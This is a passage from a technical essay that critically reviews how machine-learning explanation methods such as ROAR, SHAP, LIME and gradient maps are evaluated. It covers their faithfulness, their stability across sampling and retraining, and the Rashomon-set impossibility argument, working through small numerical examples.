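2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their average accuracy on the altered test images.

An explanation method scores better when accuracy falls further. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets.

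Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than deleting pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of deletion. They also did no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image, didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

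Squaring the scores without averaging them lifted the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring can only change the order of the pixels if some scores are negative. So part of the poor result came from ROAR's ranking, which put pixels that counted strongly against the class at the bottom.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. With integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better.

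The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that retraining shows which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to a particular model. Suppose x3 always equals x1 in the data. A correct explanation of g ranks x1 above x3. But if we delete x1 and retrain, the new network can use x3 instead without losing accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of deletion partly because features can be redundant in this way.

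I think their own artificial example favours the objection more than they allow.

The data have 16 features, all of which share a source of noise, but only four carry any signal. A ranking that puts the 12 signal-free features first scores fairly well without retraining, because the original linear model's accuracy falls quickly as they are deleted. The same ranking gets the worst possible score under ROAR, which retrains the model after each deletion, because accuracy holds until all 12 are gone. Hooker and colleagues consider the fairly good score a mistake. But a linear model can use the 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four, so the fitted model does use them. An explanation that gave them no credit would therefore be wrong about the model, even though it would correctly show which features carry signal.

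*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method deletes exactly the pixels of a bird, for example, the network can learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

The shape of the deleted region also affects ROAR scores in another way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; latest version from a 2026 workshop) compared two ways of deleting half of each image at random. Accuracy on the CUB-200 dataset was 71% after deleting scattered pixels and 28% after deleting a single rectangle. Neither method depends on the model, yet the rectangles would score much better as an explanation under ROAR.

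They then blurred the maps of several explanation methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter improved it in 74. On ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR intended to reduce side effects of deletion, blurring improved the score in 78 comparisons and the other filter in 76. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. But they cast doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tend to delete whole objects, so some of their lead may come from the shape of what they delete.

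This problem seems to have no complete solution. Keeping the model fixed means measuring its behaviour on inputs it was never trained for, while retraining it on those inputs produces a different model. Blurred patches like those of Binder and colleagues are a reasonable compromise for photographs, but the images are still altered. The problem also affects explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores by running the model on altered inputs.

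### Models whose contributions are known

Researchers can test explanations without deletion by using a model whose workings are already known. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that add up separate parts, each of which depends on only a few features, so the value of each part is its true contribution to the output. They generated 2,000 such formulas and also trained additive models on real data, some built from smooth curves and some from small neural networks.

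The table gives the average error for LIME and SHAP on the trained models, measured as the cosine distance between their scores and the true contributions. The distance is 0 when the two are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | LIME, curves | LIME, neural network | SHAP, curves | SHAP, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 0.709 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
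| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.781 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| FICO (credit) | 0.949 | 0.193 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| MNIST (digits) | – | 0.253 | – | 0.049 |

This test suits SHAP unusually well, which helps explain its excellent results. When a part of the model reads several features, Carmichael and Scheirer compare that part's contribution with the sum of the features' scores. In g, x1 and x2 belong to the same part, so scores of 1/2 and 1/2 would have the same error as 0.9 and 0.1. Shapley values add up correctly by definition. If the model is a plain sum of its parts and absent features take their values from background data, exact Shapley values would have no error in this test. The small errors in the table therefore mostly measure how well SHAP estimates Shapley values. The test does not assess how SHAP divides credit within an interaction, which is the difficult question.

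Every method's errors grew as Carmichael and Scheirer added features and interactions to the generated formulas. They argue that methods that do poorly on these models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions. This is a fair inference for LIME, whose errors were large even on simple models.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues ran a similar check on a medical model that used answers to an American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. Such a model is called a glass box because anyone can read these contributions directly from it. They compared the model's exact feature importances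 with those that KernelSHAP and LIME recovered.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely each method's ranking of features matched the true ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. KernelSHAP scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500, so it ordered about 86% and then 93.5% of the pairs correctly. LIME stayed near 0.63, or about 81% of pairs, regardless of the number of samples. The overlap between LIME's ten most important features and the true ten was 0.45, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. This means that about six of LIME's ten were correct, although the paper describes LIME as getting roughly half of them wrong.

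An explainable boosting machine is not a neural network, so these figures can't be read as error rates for networks. But KernelSHAP and LIME work the same way on a network and have the same sampling problems. A network can also combine many features at once, which should make it harder for these methods to explain.

Another limit is that the study tested importances averaged over many people, not explanations of single decisions. The sample sizes appear to count the people whose explanations were averaged rather than subsets of features, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues also report sample sizes for TreeSHAP, which doesn't sample subsets of features. If so, the rise from 0.724 to 0.870 shows that an average over more people is more reliable, not that any one person's explanation improved.

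### Explanations that work backwards from the output

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested for a more specific fault, which they call explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation uses the model's output to justify the decision after the fact, instead of tracing how the inputs led to it. For example, it might present a feature as a cause of the output when the two are only correlated.

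In one test, researchers trained models on data with some irrelevant features, then made one of those features track the correct answer only at test time. In an image task, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture of a square. In a text task, they inserted the word "peach" into most of the positive sentences. The models had not learned to use these additions, so a good explanation should ignore them.

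For a small neural network on tabular data, the match between SHAP's scores and the truly relevant features fell from 88.4% to 83.3%. The match for LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion fell by 4 to 5.5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues propose a correction that shrinks any score that fluctuates when the input changes slightly. The correction made the methods an average of 1.8 percentage points less susceptible to the planted feature, according to their own inversion score.

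That score is hard to interpret. One of its two components measures whether the explanation's score for a feature changes in step with the output when the feature is altered. A strong correlation counts as a fault, even though a faithful explanation should also produce one. The paper is also inconsistent about this component, since one passage associates a high value with less inversion and the formula treats it as more.

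The test also assumes that the models don't respond to the planted features, which high accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee. An image network applies the same filters everywhere, including to a bright pixel in the corner, and a language model that has learned to detect "apple" and "banana" may well react to "peach". Some of the credit that Tan and colleagues count as inversion could therefore be correct.

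The function g doesn't depend on x3, so we can plant a feature by setting x3 equal to g's output. Gradients, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline still give x3 a score of 0, because they compare outputs of g, which don't change with x3. A nonzero score can come only from estimation error or from a method that uses correlations in the data, such as conditional SHAP. The experiments show that a planted feature can disturb explanations, but they don't establish that the methods work backwards from the output.

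### Which failures recur?

The table puts the results for each method side by side.

| Method | Random weights | Remove and retrain | Known contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Maps change | No better than random | – |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | No better than random | – |
| Guided Backprop | Maps hardly change on ordinary images | No better than random | – |
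| Grad-CAM | Maps change | Good on CIFAR-10 | – |
| SHAP | Maps change (DeepSHAP) | Poor on CIFAR-10 (DeepSHAP) | Small errors on additive models |
| LIME | – | – | Large errors on several models |

The most consistent finding is that LIME makes errors. They appear on additive curves, on small neural networks and on the boosting machine, where extra samples helped no more than they did in the experiments of Koriche and colleagues. More than one test also found that a map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Guided Backprop produces some of the clearest maps, but on ordinary photographs they barely depend on the network's weights, and under ROAR they did worse than random pixels.

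How well gradients score depends much more on the test. Their noisiness helps them in tests that randomize the network's weights and probably hurts them under ROAR, which favours compact regions. Guided Backprop beats them under occlusion with blurred patches. These results don't show whether gradients or Guided Backprop is more faithful, and a developer can make either look better by reporting only one test.

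*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no agreed procedure for using them. The networks in the experiments above are small or old by current standards. Song and colleagues still used ResNets in 2026, and Tan and colleagues tested a text classifier with two layers, so the error rates may be quite different for a large language model.

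## Why can the explanation of one fixed model change?

Computing an explanation twice is a simpler check than any of these tests because it needs no standard of faithfulness. If the network, the loan applicant and the decision are the same, the explanation should be too, but often it isn't. It can change because many explainers draw random samples, because users choose settings that nothing in the network determines, or because the input shifts by an amount too small to matter.

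### Random sampling

LIME and most versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples. For the small network g at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, we can estimate the Shapley value of x1 by averaging its credit over N random orders. Its credit is 1 if it comes before x2 and 0 otherwise, so a single draw has a standard deviation of 1/2. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of N draws has a standard deviation of √N/2, and their average has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). This is 0.05 for 100 draws and 0.005 for 10,000, so each extra decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many samples.

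For g, taking more samples never settles which feature ranks first, because the true scores of x1 and x2 are equal. Every order gives the credit to exactly one of them, so if N is odd, one must come out ahead, at random. A program that reported only the most important feature would name x1 in about half of its runs and x2 in the rest, even with 1,000,001 samples.

Exact ties are rare, but close scores behave similarly. Suppose the true scores are 0.30 for income and 0.28 for debt, and a single sample of either score has a standard deviation of 0.2, with independent and roughly normal errors. The table shows how often income and debt swap ranks.

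| Samples | Typical error of each score | One run puts debt first | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 8% | 14% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With 100 samples, repeating the run would change the main reason given for the decision more than a third of the time, even though each score is usually within 0.02 of the truth. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, prove a bound that doesn't assume the scores are normally distributed. If the variances of two independent scores add up to at most ε times the squared gap between their true values, a run puts them in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε. To guarantee the right order for income and debt with 95% probability, we would need 4,000 samples, or 16,000 if the gap were half as wide.

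Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often such changes happen. They trained five kinds of model, two of them neural networks, on four tables of data about loans, income and diabetes. They used SHAP to explain each test case five times, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare per case. Each run on a case used the same trained model but drew a new random background of 100 training rows to stand in for absent features.

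With a transformer network designed for tables, the top feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments. For 67.7% of the borrowers, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. The problem depends heavily on the data, since with the same type of network the top feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of pairs of runs on the two smaller datasets.

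The scores barely moved. Hwang and colleagues also measured the ordinary distance between two lists of scores, and on the credit data no pair exceeded their threshold for a large change. They call this an illusion of stability. The threshold is rather lenient here because it is based on scores whose sizes add up to 0.4 for every borrower, and a borrower with a low predicted risk may have much smaller scores. The rankings still changed, so a lender who tells rejected applicants their main reasons would send different letters after different runs.

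An explanation can change greatly between runs even when the prediction is confident. The network rated one German applicant a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. One run gave the loan amount, existing credits and duration as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, checking account and credit history. Over five runs, "existing credits" ranked between 2nd and 11th. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

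### More samples, better samples and intervals

Taking more samples reduces the variation but does not eliminate it. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 rows to 1,600, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19% on the credit data. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the noise only to a quarter, and close scores still changed places. Larger backgrounds also take longer to compute, and explaining the 9,000 test borrowers once with 100 rows already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

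One can also choose the samples better. With ten features, Kernel SHAP samples subsets of size one for its regression about 2.8 times as often as subsets of size five. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, calculated how much each subset can influence the regression, which statisticians call its leverage score. They found that every subset size should be equally likely. Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size at random and then a random subset of that size. It also draws each subset together with its complement.

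Pairing helps because the errors in a pair partly cancel. The same idea removes all the randomness for g if we pair each random order with its reverse. One order puts x1 before x2 and the other puts it after, so every pair gives each feature exactly 1/2.

For n features, Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n log n + n/ε model evaluations to guarantee, with a fixed high probability, that

Σ (estimated score − Shapley value)² ≤ ε × γ × Σ (Shapley value)²

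γ measures how badly additive scores fit the model's outputs on partial inputs. It is 0 for a model that only adds up its features and 3 for g. The guarantee is therefore weakest for models with strong interactions, which are also the hardest to summarise with one score per feature. Musco and Witter say that later work has also proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP.

In tests on tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute, the method's average squared error was about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard software. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so Kernel SHAP would need about twice as many samples to match it.

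Leverage SHAP would probably not have helped with the unstable credit explanations. The credit dataset has ten features, which form 1,024 subsets, and Hwang and colleagues allowed 1,024 evaluations per background row, enough to cover every subset. The variation must therefore come mostly from the choice of background rows, which Musco and Witter treat as fixed. Hwang and colleagues tried CTE, a method that selects background rows that represent the training data well. It reduced disagreement about the top feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on the credit data, but slightly increased it on the two smaller datasets.

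If some noise is unavoidable, an explanation can include an estimate of it. Slack (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations For ML*, describes BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which return a probability distribution for each score. A user can choose an interval width, and the program estimates how many samples it requires. In one example, a 95% interval of width 0.01 required 7,634 altered copies of an image. Slack reports that BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the right value 94.8% to 97.2% of the time on four datasets. BayesSHAP's intervals were too narrow and contained it only 88% to 90% of the time.

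Such an interval covers only sampling error. LIME gives x1 in g a coefficient of 0.27 when the kernel width is 1. More samples would narrow the interval around 0.27 but wouldn't show whether 1 was a sensible kernel width. BayesLIME does report separately how badly the linear model fits, and that error doesn't go away with more samples.

Another option is to report only the reliable part of the ranking. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explainer 50 times per case and looked for the longest list of top features whose score distributions were clearly separated. On two of their four datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. They used the same background data throughout, and their models were not neural networks, which may explain the apparent conflict with the credit results. Fixing the background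 makes SHAP more repeatable, but it also makes the explanation depend on one particular choice of rows.

### Settings and methods

A user's choices can change the ranking of features even when there is no sampling error. Consider the linear model f = 2x1 + x2 at the input (1, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the exact Shapley values are 2 for x1 and 3 for x2. With a baseline of (0, 2), they are 2 and 1, so x1 ranks first. Repeated runs with the same baseline would not reveal this problem, because they all give the same answer. Likewise, repeated runs of LIME with the same kernel width would not reveal whether a different width changes the ranking.

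Switching to another method changes the explanation too. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem and studied how people who use explanations deal with it. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026), 84% of the users in that study had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and they had no standard way to resolve them. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients often contradicted one another on four real datasets.

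Methods can conflict in this way without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different quantities, as occlusion and the Shapley value do for g. Averaging their scores for x1, 0 and 1/2, would not help, because the result, 1/4, measures neither quantity.

Elangovan and Ting found that the choice of explanation method can affect which network's explanations appear more stable. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. All three reached an AUC above 99%, where AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For each network, they compared a heat map from epoch 8 (the eighth pass through the training data), when most of the network was still frozen, with one from epoch 19, after fine-tuning.

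The network therefore changed between the two maps, so this is not a test of a fixed model. Elangovan and Ting also varied the architecture and the explanation method, using LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two variants of Grad-CAM that weight the gradients differently. They included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, so that corrected mistakes could not explain the changes.

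They measured stability mainly by the overlap between the highlighted regions, which is the area both maps highlight divided by the total area that either highlights. They also reported the correlation between the two maps. Higher values mean more stability on both measures.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
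| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

InceptionV3 has the most overlap under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last both times, so Elangovan and Ting exaggerate when they call this a complete reversal. Ranking the three networks by correlation instead of overlap does exactly reverse their order for each explanation method, so ResNet50V2 comes first.

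One possible reason is that large highlighted regions overlap easily. If two unrelated maps each highlight 80% of an image, their expected overlap is about 0.67. A network with diffuse maps could therefore look stable even if the pattern inside them had changed completely. Elangovan and Ting want anyone who claims explanations are stable to name the explanation method. The table suggests they should also name the similarity measure.

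### Small changes of the input

If two applicants differ by one dollar of income, we would expect their explanations to be nearly the same. A common way to measure this is the local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced for explanations in 2018:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance of x

E(x) is the list of scores for input x, and the bars denote ordinary distance. L(x) is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. If L(x) is low, no nearby input has a very different explanation.

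The gradient of g does badly on this measure. Between (0.5, 0.49, 1) and (0.5, 0.51, 1), the output changes by only 0.01, but the gradient changes by √2, about 71 times the 0.02 change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two points move closer together on either side of the bend, where x1 + x2 = 1.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero are much steadier. Their scores go from (0.5, 0.49, 0) to about (0.495, 0.505, 0), a ratio of only 0.8. As in the credit data, this small change still reorders the scores, and the top feature changes from x1 to x2. The new order is correct because x2 is now larger than x1.

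How much the gradient changes with the input depends on the model's curvature. If the input of a smooth function f moves by a small step δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient hardly changes where f is nearly linear, because H is small there, but a tiny step can change it completely where f bends sharply. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where the pieces meet.

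We can see the effect of curvature by rounding off the bend in g. If we replace ReLU(a) with log(1 + e^(10a))/10, the gradient for x1 falls from 0.525 to 0.475 between the same two points, instead of from 1 to 0. But the rounded function is a different model, and at (0.5, 0.5, 1) it outputs 0.93, where g outputs 1.

Images make the problem worse because small changes to many pixels add up. If each of 10,000 pixels changes by 0.01, the image moves a distance of 1, which can take it across many bends although nobody would notice the difference. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) cites Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), the usual reference for this fragility, as evidence that small input changes can substantially alter the ranking of features.

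The Lipschitz ratio describes the worst nearby input, which matters if someone might tamper with the input. A method with a bad worst case can still be stable on average. Sengupta and colleagues measure the average change under random noise, which is closer to ordinary use. On their stability score, integrated gradients scored 0.992 out of 1 for a network that classifies small photographs.

### When should an explanation change?

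An explainer that returns the same scores for every input has a Lipschitz ratio of 0. It could always give the scores 0, 0 and 1 for g, crediting only the feature that g does not use, and still pass every test of stability.

Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explainer. Its stability from one time step to the next was 1.0, the highest possible score, but its top features were useless for prediction, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) of about 0. The gradient multiplied by the input had a stability of only 0.21 but an R² of 0.87. R² measures how useful the features are for prediction, not how faithful the explanation is. But the constant explainer can't be faithful, because its output doesn't depend on the model.

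Practical methods can have a milder form of the same fault. Hwang and colleagues also tried a background of 100 representative points, chosen by clustering the training data. This made SHAP much more repeatable, with nearly the same explanation every time. They then compared the results with SHAP's output when the background was the whole training set. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed from this reference in 89% of comparisons with the clustered background, against 6% with randomly chosen rows. Someone who chose between the two backgrounds by repeatability alone would pick the less accurate one.

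Whether a change is a fault depends on what the explanation is meant to show. If only the random seed differs, neither the model nor the question has changed, so any change in the scores is error. If the input changes, the right answer may change too, as the slope of g does at the bend. An explanation meant to give the slope would be wrong on at least one side of the bend if it stayed the same. A user who wants to know what produced the output, rather than what a tiny increase in the input would do, needs another method instead of a smoothed gradient.

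The Lipschitz ratio doesn't take this into account, because it only compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input. According to Conti and colleagues' paper on separability, Agarwal and colleagues object that the ratio assumes the model treats nearby inputs alike. They propose dividing by the change in the model's output or internal representation instead. Dividing by the output change avoids penalising an explanation that changes because the output changed. But it still penalises the gradient of g, which is correct at both points, because g's output moved by only 0.01. The revised ratio therefore doesn't test faithfulness either.

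### Guarantees from sampling

Some explanations only name a set of features, and one way to test them is to check whether the decision stays the same when more of the input is restored. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give an example in which LIME selected the parts of a photograph that led a network to recognise a loggerhead turtle. The network still classified the photograph as "loggerhead turtle" with only those parts visible, but classified it as "coral reef" when three more patches were restored.

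Jin and colleagues define the stability rate τ as the probability that the decision stays the same when up to r further features, chosen at random, are added to the explanation. For g, the explanation {x1} has a stability rate of 1, since adding x2 or x3 leaves the output at 1. The rate measures the stability of the decision, so a high rate doesn't guarantee that LIME would return the same features if it were run again, or for a slightly different photograph.

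Checking every possible addition is impossible for an image with 196 patches, so they draw N additions at random and count how many leave the decision unchanged. The observed share is within ε of τ with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough. For an error of at most 0.01, 18,445 are enough, because precision again improves only with the square root of the number of samples. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, and the method works on any model whose outputs one can observe.

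If none of the sampled additions changes the decision, fewer samples are needed for a useful statement. After 299 samples in a row without a change, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions would change the decision. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard" stability, which is misleading because the term otherwise means that no addition changes the decision, and the remaining 1% may include many that do. Ruling them all out requires a proof about the network.

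An earlier method, MuS, gives guarantees without exceptions, but for a smoothed model that averages the network's outputs over inputs with randomly hidden features. If each feature stays visible with probability 1/4, its guarantees can cover at most two added features, and the smoothed model is less accurate than the original. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing often improves the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. But the explanation then describes the smoothed model, so smoothing only helps someone willing to use that model for the decisions as well.

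One study compared explanation methods on 2,000 photographs and about 10,000 tweets, keeping the top 25% of features. For the image networks, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all the methods beat a random choice of features. For the language model, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

A high stability rate is subject to the same objection as a constant explanation. The set of all features is always perfectly stable, because there is nothing left to add. The definition also compares the decision after features are added with the decision on the explanation alone, not with the network's original decision. For example, the "x1 and x2" network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), outputs 1 at (1, 1, 1). With only x3 visible and the rest set to 0, it outputs 0, and adding either x1 or x2 alone does not change this. For one added feature, {x3} therefore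 has a stability rate of 1, although x3 has no effect on the network and the stable output of 0 differs from the original output of 1.

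## What happens to explanations when the model is retrained?

Companies retrain their models as new data arrive, and retraining can change an explanation even when it doesn't change the predictions. Suppose a lender's data record each applicant's income twice, as x1 and x2, and the two columns always agree. A model that computes f = x1 and a model that computes f = x2 then give the same output for every applicant in the data. But gradients, occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients, computed at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, all give x1 and x2 scores of 1 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 1 for the second.

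Both explanations are faithful, because the first model ignores x2 and the second ignores x1. The difference matters when the columns don't match. If a clerk mistypes x2 as 0, the first model still outputs 1 but the second outputs 0.

Training can easily rank either column first. Take a linear model w1x1 + w2x2 that starts with small random weights and learns by gradient descent to output the income. Because x1 equals x2 in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount. The sum w1 + w2 moves to 1, but the difference w1 − w2 never changes. Starting weights of 0.3 and 0.1 end as 0.6 and 0.4, while 0.1 and 0.3 end as 0.4 and 0.6. The random starting weights therefore determine which column ranks first, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

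A task's Rashomon set contains every model whose average error is within some chosen ε of the best model's. These models predict about equally well but may compute different functions. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In the income example, the set contains w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 for every w, even if ε is 0.

Weight can move between two features with little added error even if they are not identical, as long as they are highly correlated. Suppose x1 and x2 each have variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the best model is (x1 + x2)/2. Moving an amount t of weight from x2 to x1 adds t² × 2(1 − ρ) to the mean squared error. If ρ is 0.98, moving all the weight to x1 adds only 0.01, about 1% of the output's variance. If the features are uncorrelated, it adds 0.5, which equals the output's variance.

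### Can one ranking suit every model?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this kind of example into a theorem. Their work is a preprint by three independent researchers, and most of their experiments use tree ensembles. They consider global rankings, in which each feature has one importance score per model, such as the average size of its SHAP value over many inputs. A ranking can have three desirable properties:

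- **Faithful:** it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model in the class.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (Integrated gradients have an unrelated property of the same name.)

The premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model scores j above k and another scores k above j. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the model that scores k higher, so it isn't faithful to that model. Therefore no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. In the income example, a fixed ranking with x1 on top is wrong about f = x2, and the reverse ranking is wrong about f = x1.

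Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. This rules out logical errors but doesn't show that the definitions are right. "Faithful" here only means that the ranking matches the scores, whatever method produced them. If the scores assigned all the importance to a feature that the model ignores, a ranking that repeated the mistake would count as faithful.

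The definitions also don't quite support the paper's slogan, which is to pick two of the three properties. A faithful ranking must put x1 above x2 when the model is f = x1, and x2 above x1 when it is f = x2. A stable ranking can't do both. Giving up completeness allows a tie, but a tie isn't faithful to either model.

The slogan works if we require only that a ranking never reverse an order found in the model. A tie reverses nothing, so it meets this requirement for both models. Caraker and colleagues in effect switch to this weaker requirement when they evaluate ensembles, since they count only stated orders that disagree with a model. But a ranking that ties all the features also meets it for every model, and is as useless as the constant explainer of Sengupta and colleagues.

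Correlation is not part of the theorem, so the theorem applies to correlated features only if they satisfy its premise. Caraker and colleagues argue that random training will produce both orders whenever two features in a group have any positive correlation. That claim is too strong, because their argument requires the two features to play the same role in the data, and correlated features often don't. In their own test on Lending Club loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much. None of the correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

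### How often do rankings change?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed between models. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. When two features carry nearly the same information, a random choice of rows can decide which one the first tree uses, leaving less for the other to explain in later trees.

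In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable, meaning that at least three of the 20 models ranked the pair differently from the rest. The survey counted any such pair, including those near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a lower bound because testing 20 models often misses a pair that is only just unstable. But it can also count a stable pair as unstable. They calculate that a pair that changes order in only 5% of models, half the threshold, still has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance that at least one would be counted as unstable would be about 90%. This may partly explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features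 and 93% for the others.

Caraker and colleagues looked more closely at a breast cancer dataset, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. Across 50 models with the same training rows and test set, 23% of the pairs were unstable. When each seed also changed the split between training and test data, 37% were unstable. They attribute the difference to the test set, but a new split changes the training rows too. The least stable pair, two measurements of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98, changed order in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

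Their estimates of how severe the problem should be are less convincing. At a correlation of 0.95, their formula predicts that XGBoost will use the favoured feature about ten times as often as the other, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.6. Two of their simulations also conflict. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, the order changed 48% of the time in one simulation and never changed in the other. The problem seems well established for boosted trees, but its size on any particular dataset is hard to predict.

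### Averaging over an ensemble

To make explanations more stable across retraining, DASH trains many models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, pairs of correlated features switched order in the importance ranking 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% of the time with averages over 25 models. Resampling the explanation of a single model left the rate at 18.8%, because the variation came from training rather than from randomness in the explainer.

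Averaging alone rarely produces an exact tie. Suppose that 13 of 25 models for the income data use only x1 and 12 use only x2. The average scores are 0.52 and 0.48, and another 25 models could easily reverse them. The tie comes from a statistical test:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

M is the number of models, and the features tie if Z is below 1.96. In this example the difference is +1 for 13 models and −1 for 12, which gives a Z of about 0.2, so x1 and x2 tie.

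If the true importances differ slightly, a large enough ensemble will find the right order, but it may have to be very large. For a 95% chance of the right order, Caraker and colleagues derive

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average difference and σ is its standard deviation from one model to the next. For the two measurements of cell nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are necessary. They nevertheless report that the order never changed with ensembles of 50. Those ensembles came from a pool of only 50 models, so presumably every ensemble of 50 was the same one. Their own formula implies that an ensemble of this size gets the order wrong about 14% of the time.

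A more basic problem is that the average does not describe the deployed model. If the lender uses f = x1, an explanation that gives x2 half the credit is false, and correcting an error in x2 would never change a decision. The explanation can be wrong about the deployed model because DASH leaves that model unchanged, which Caraker and colleagues present as an advantage.

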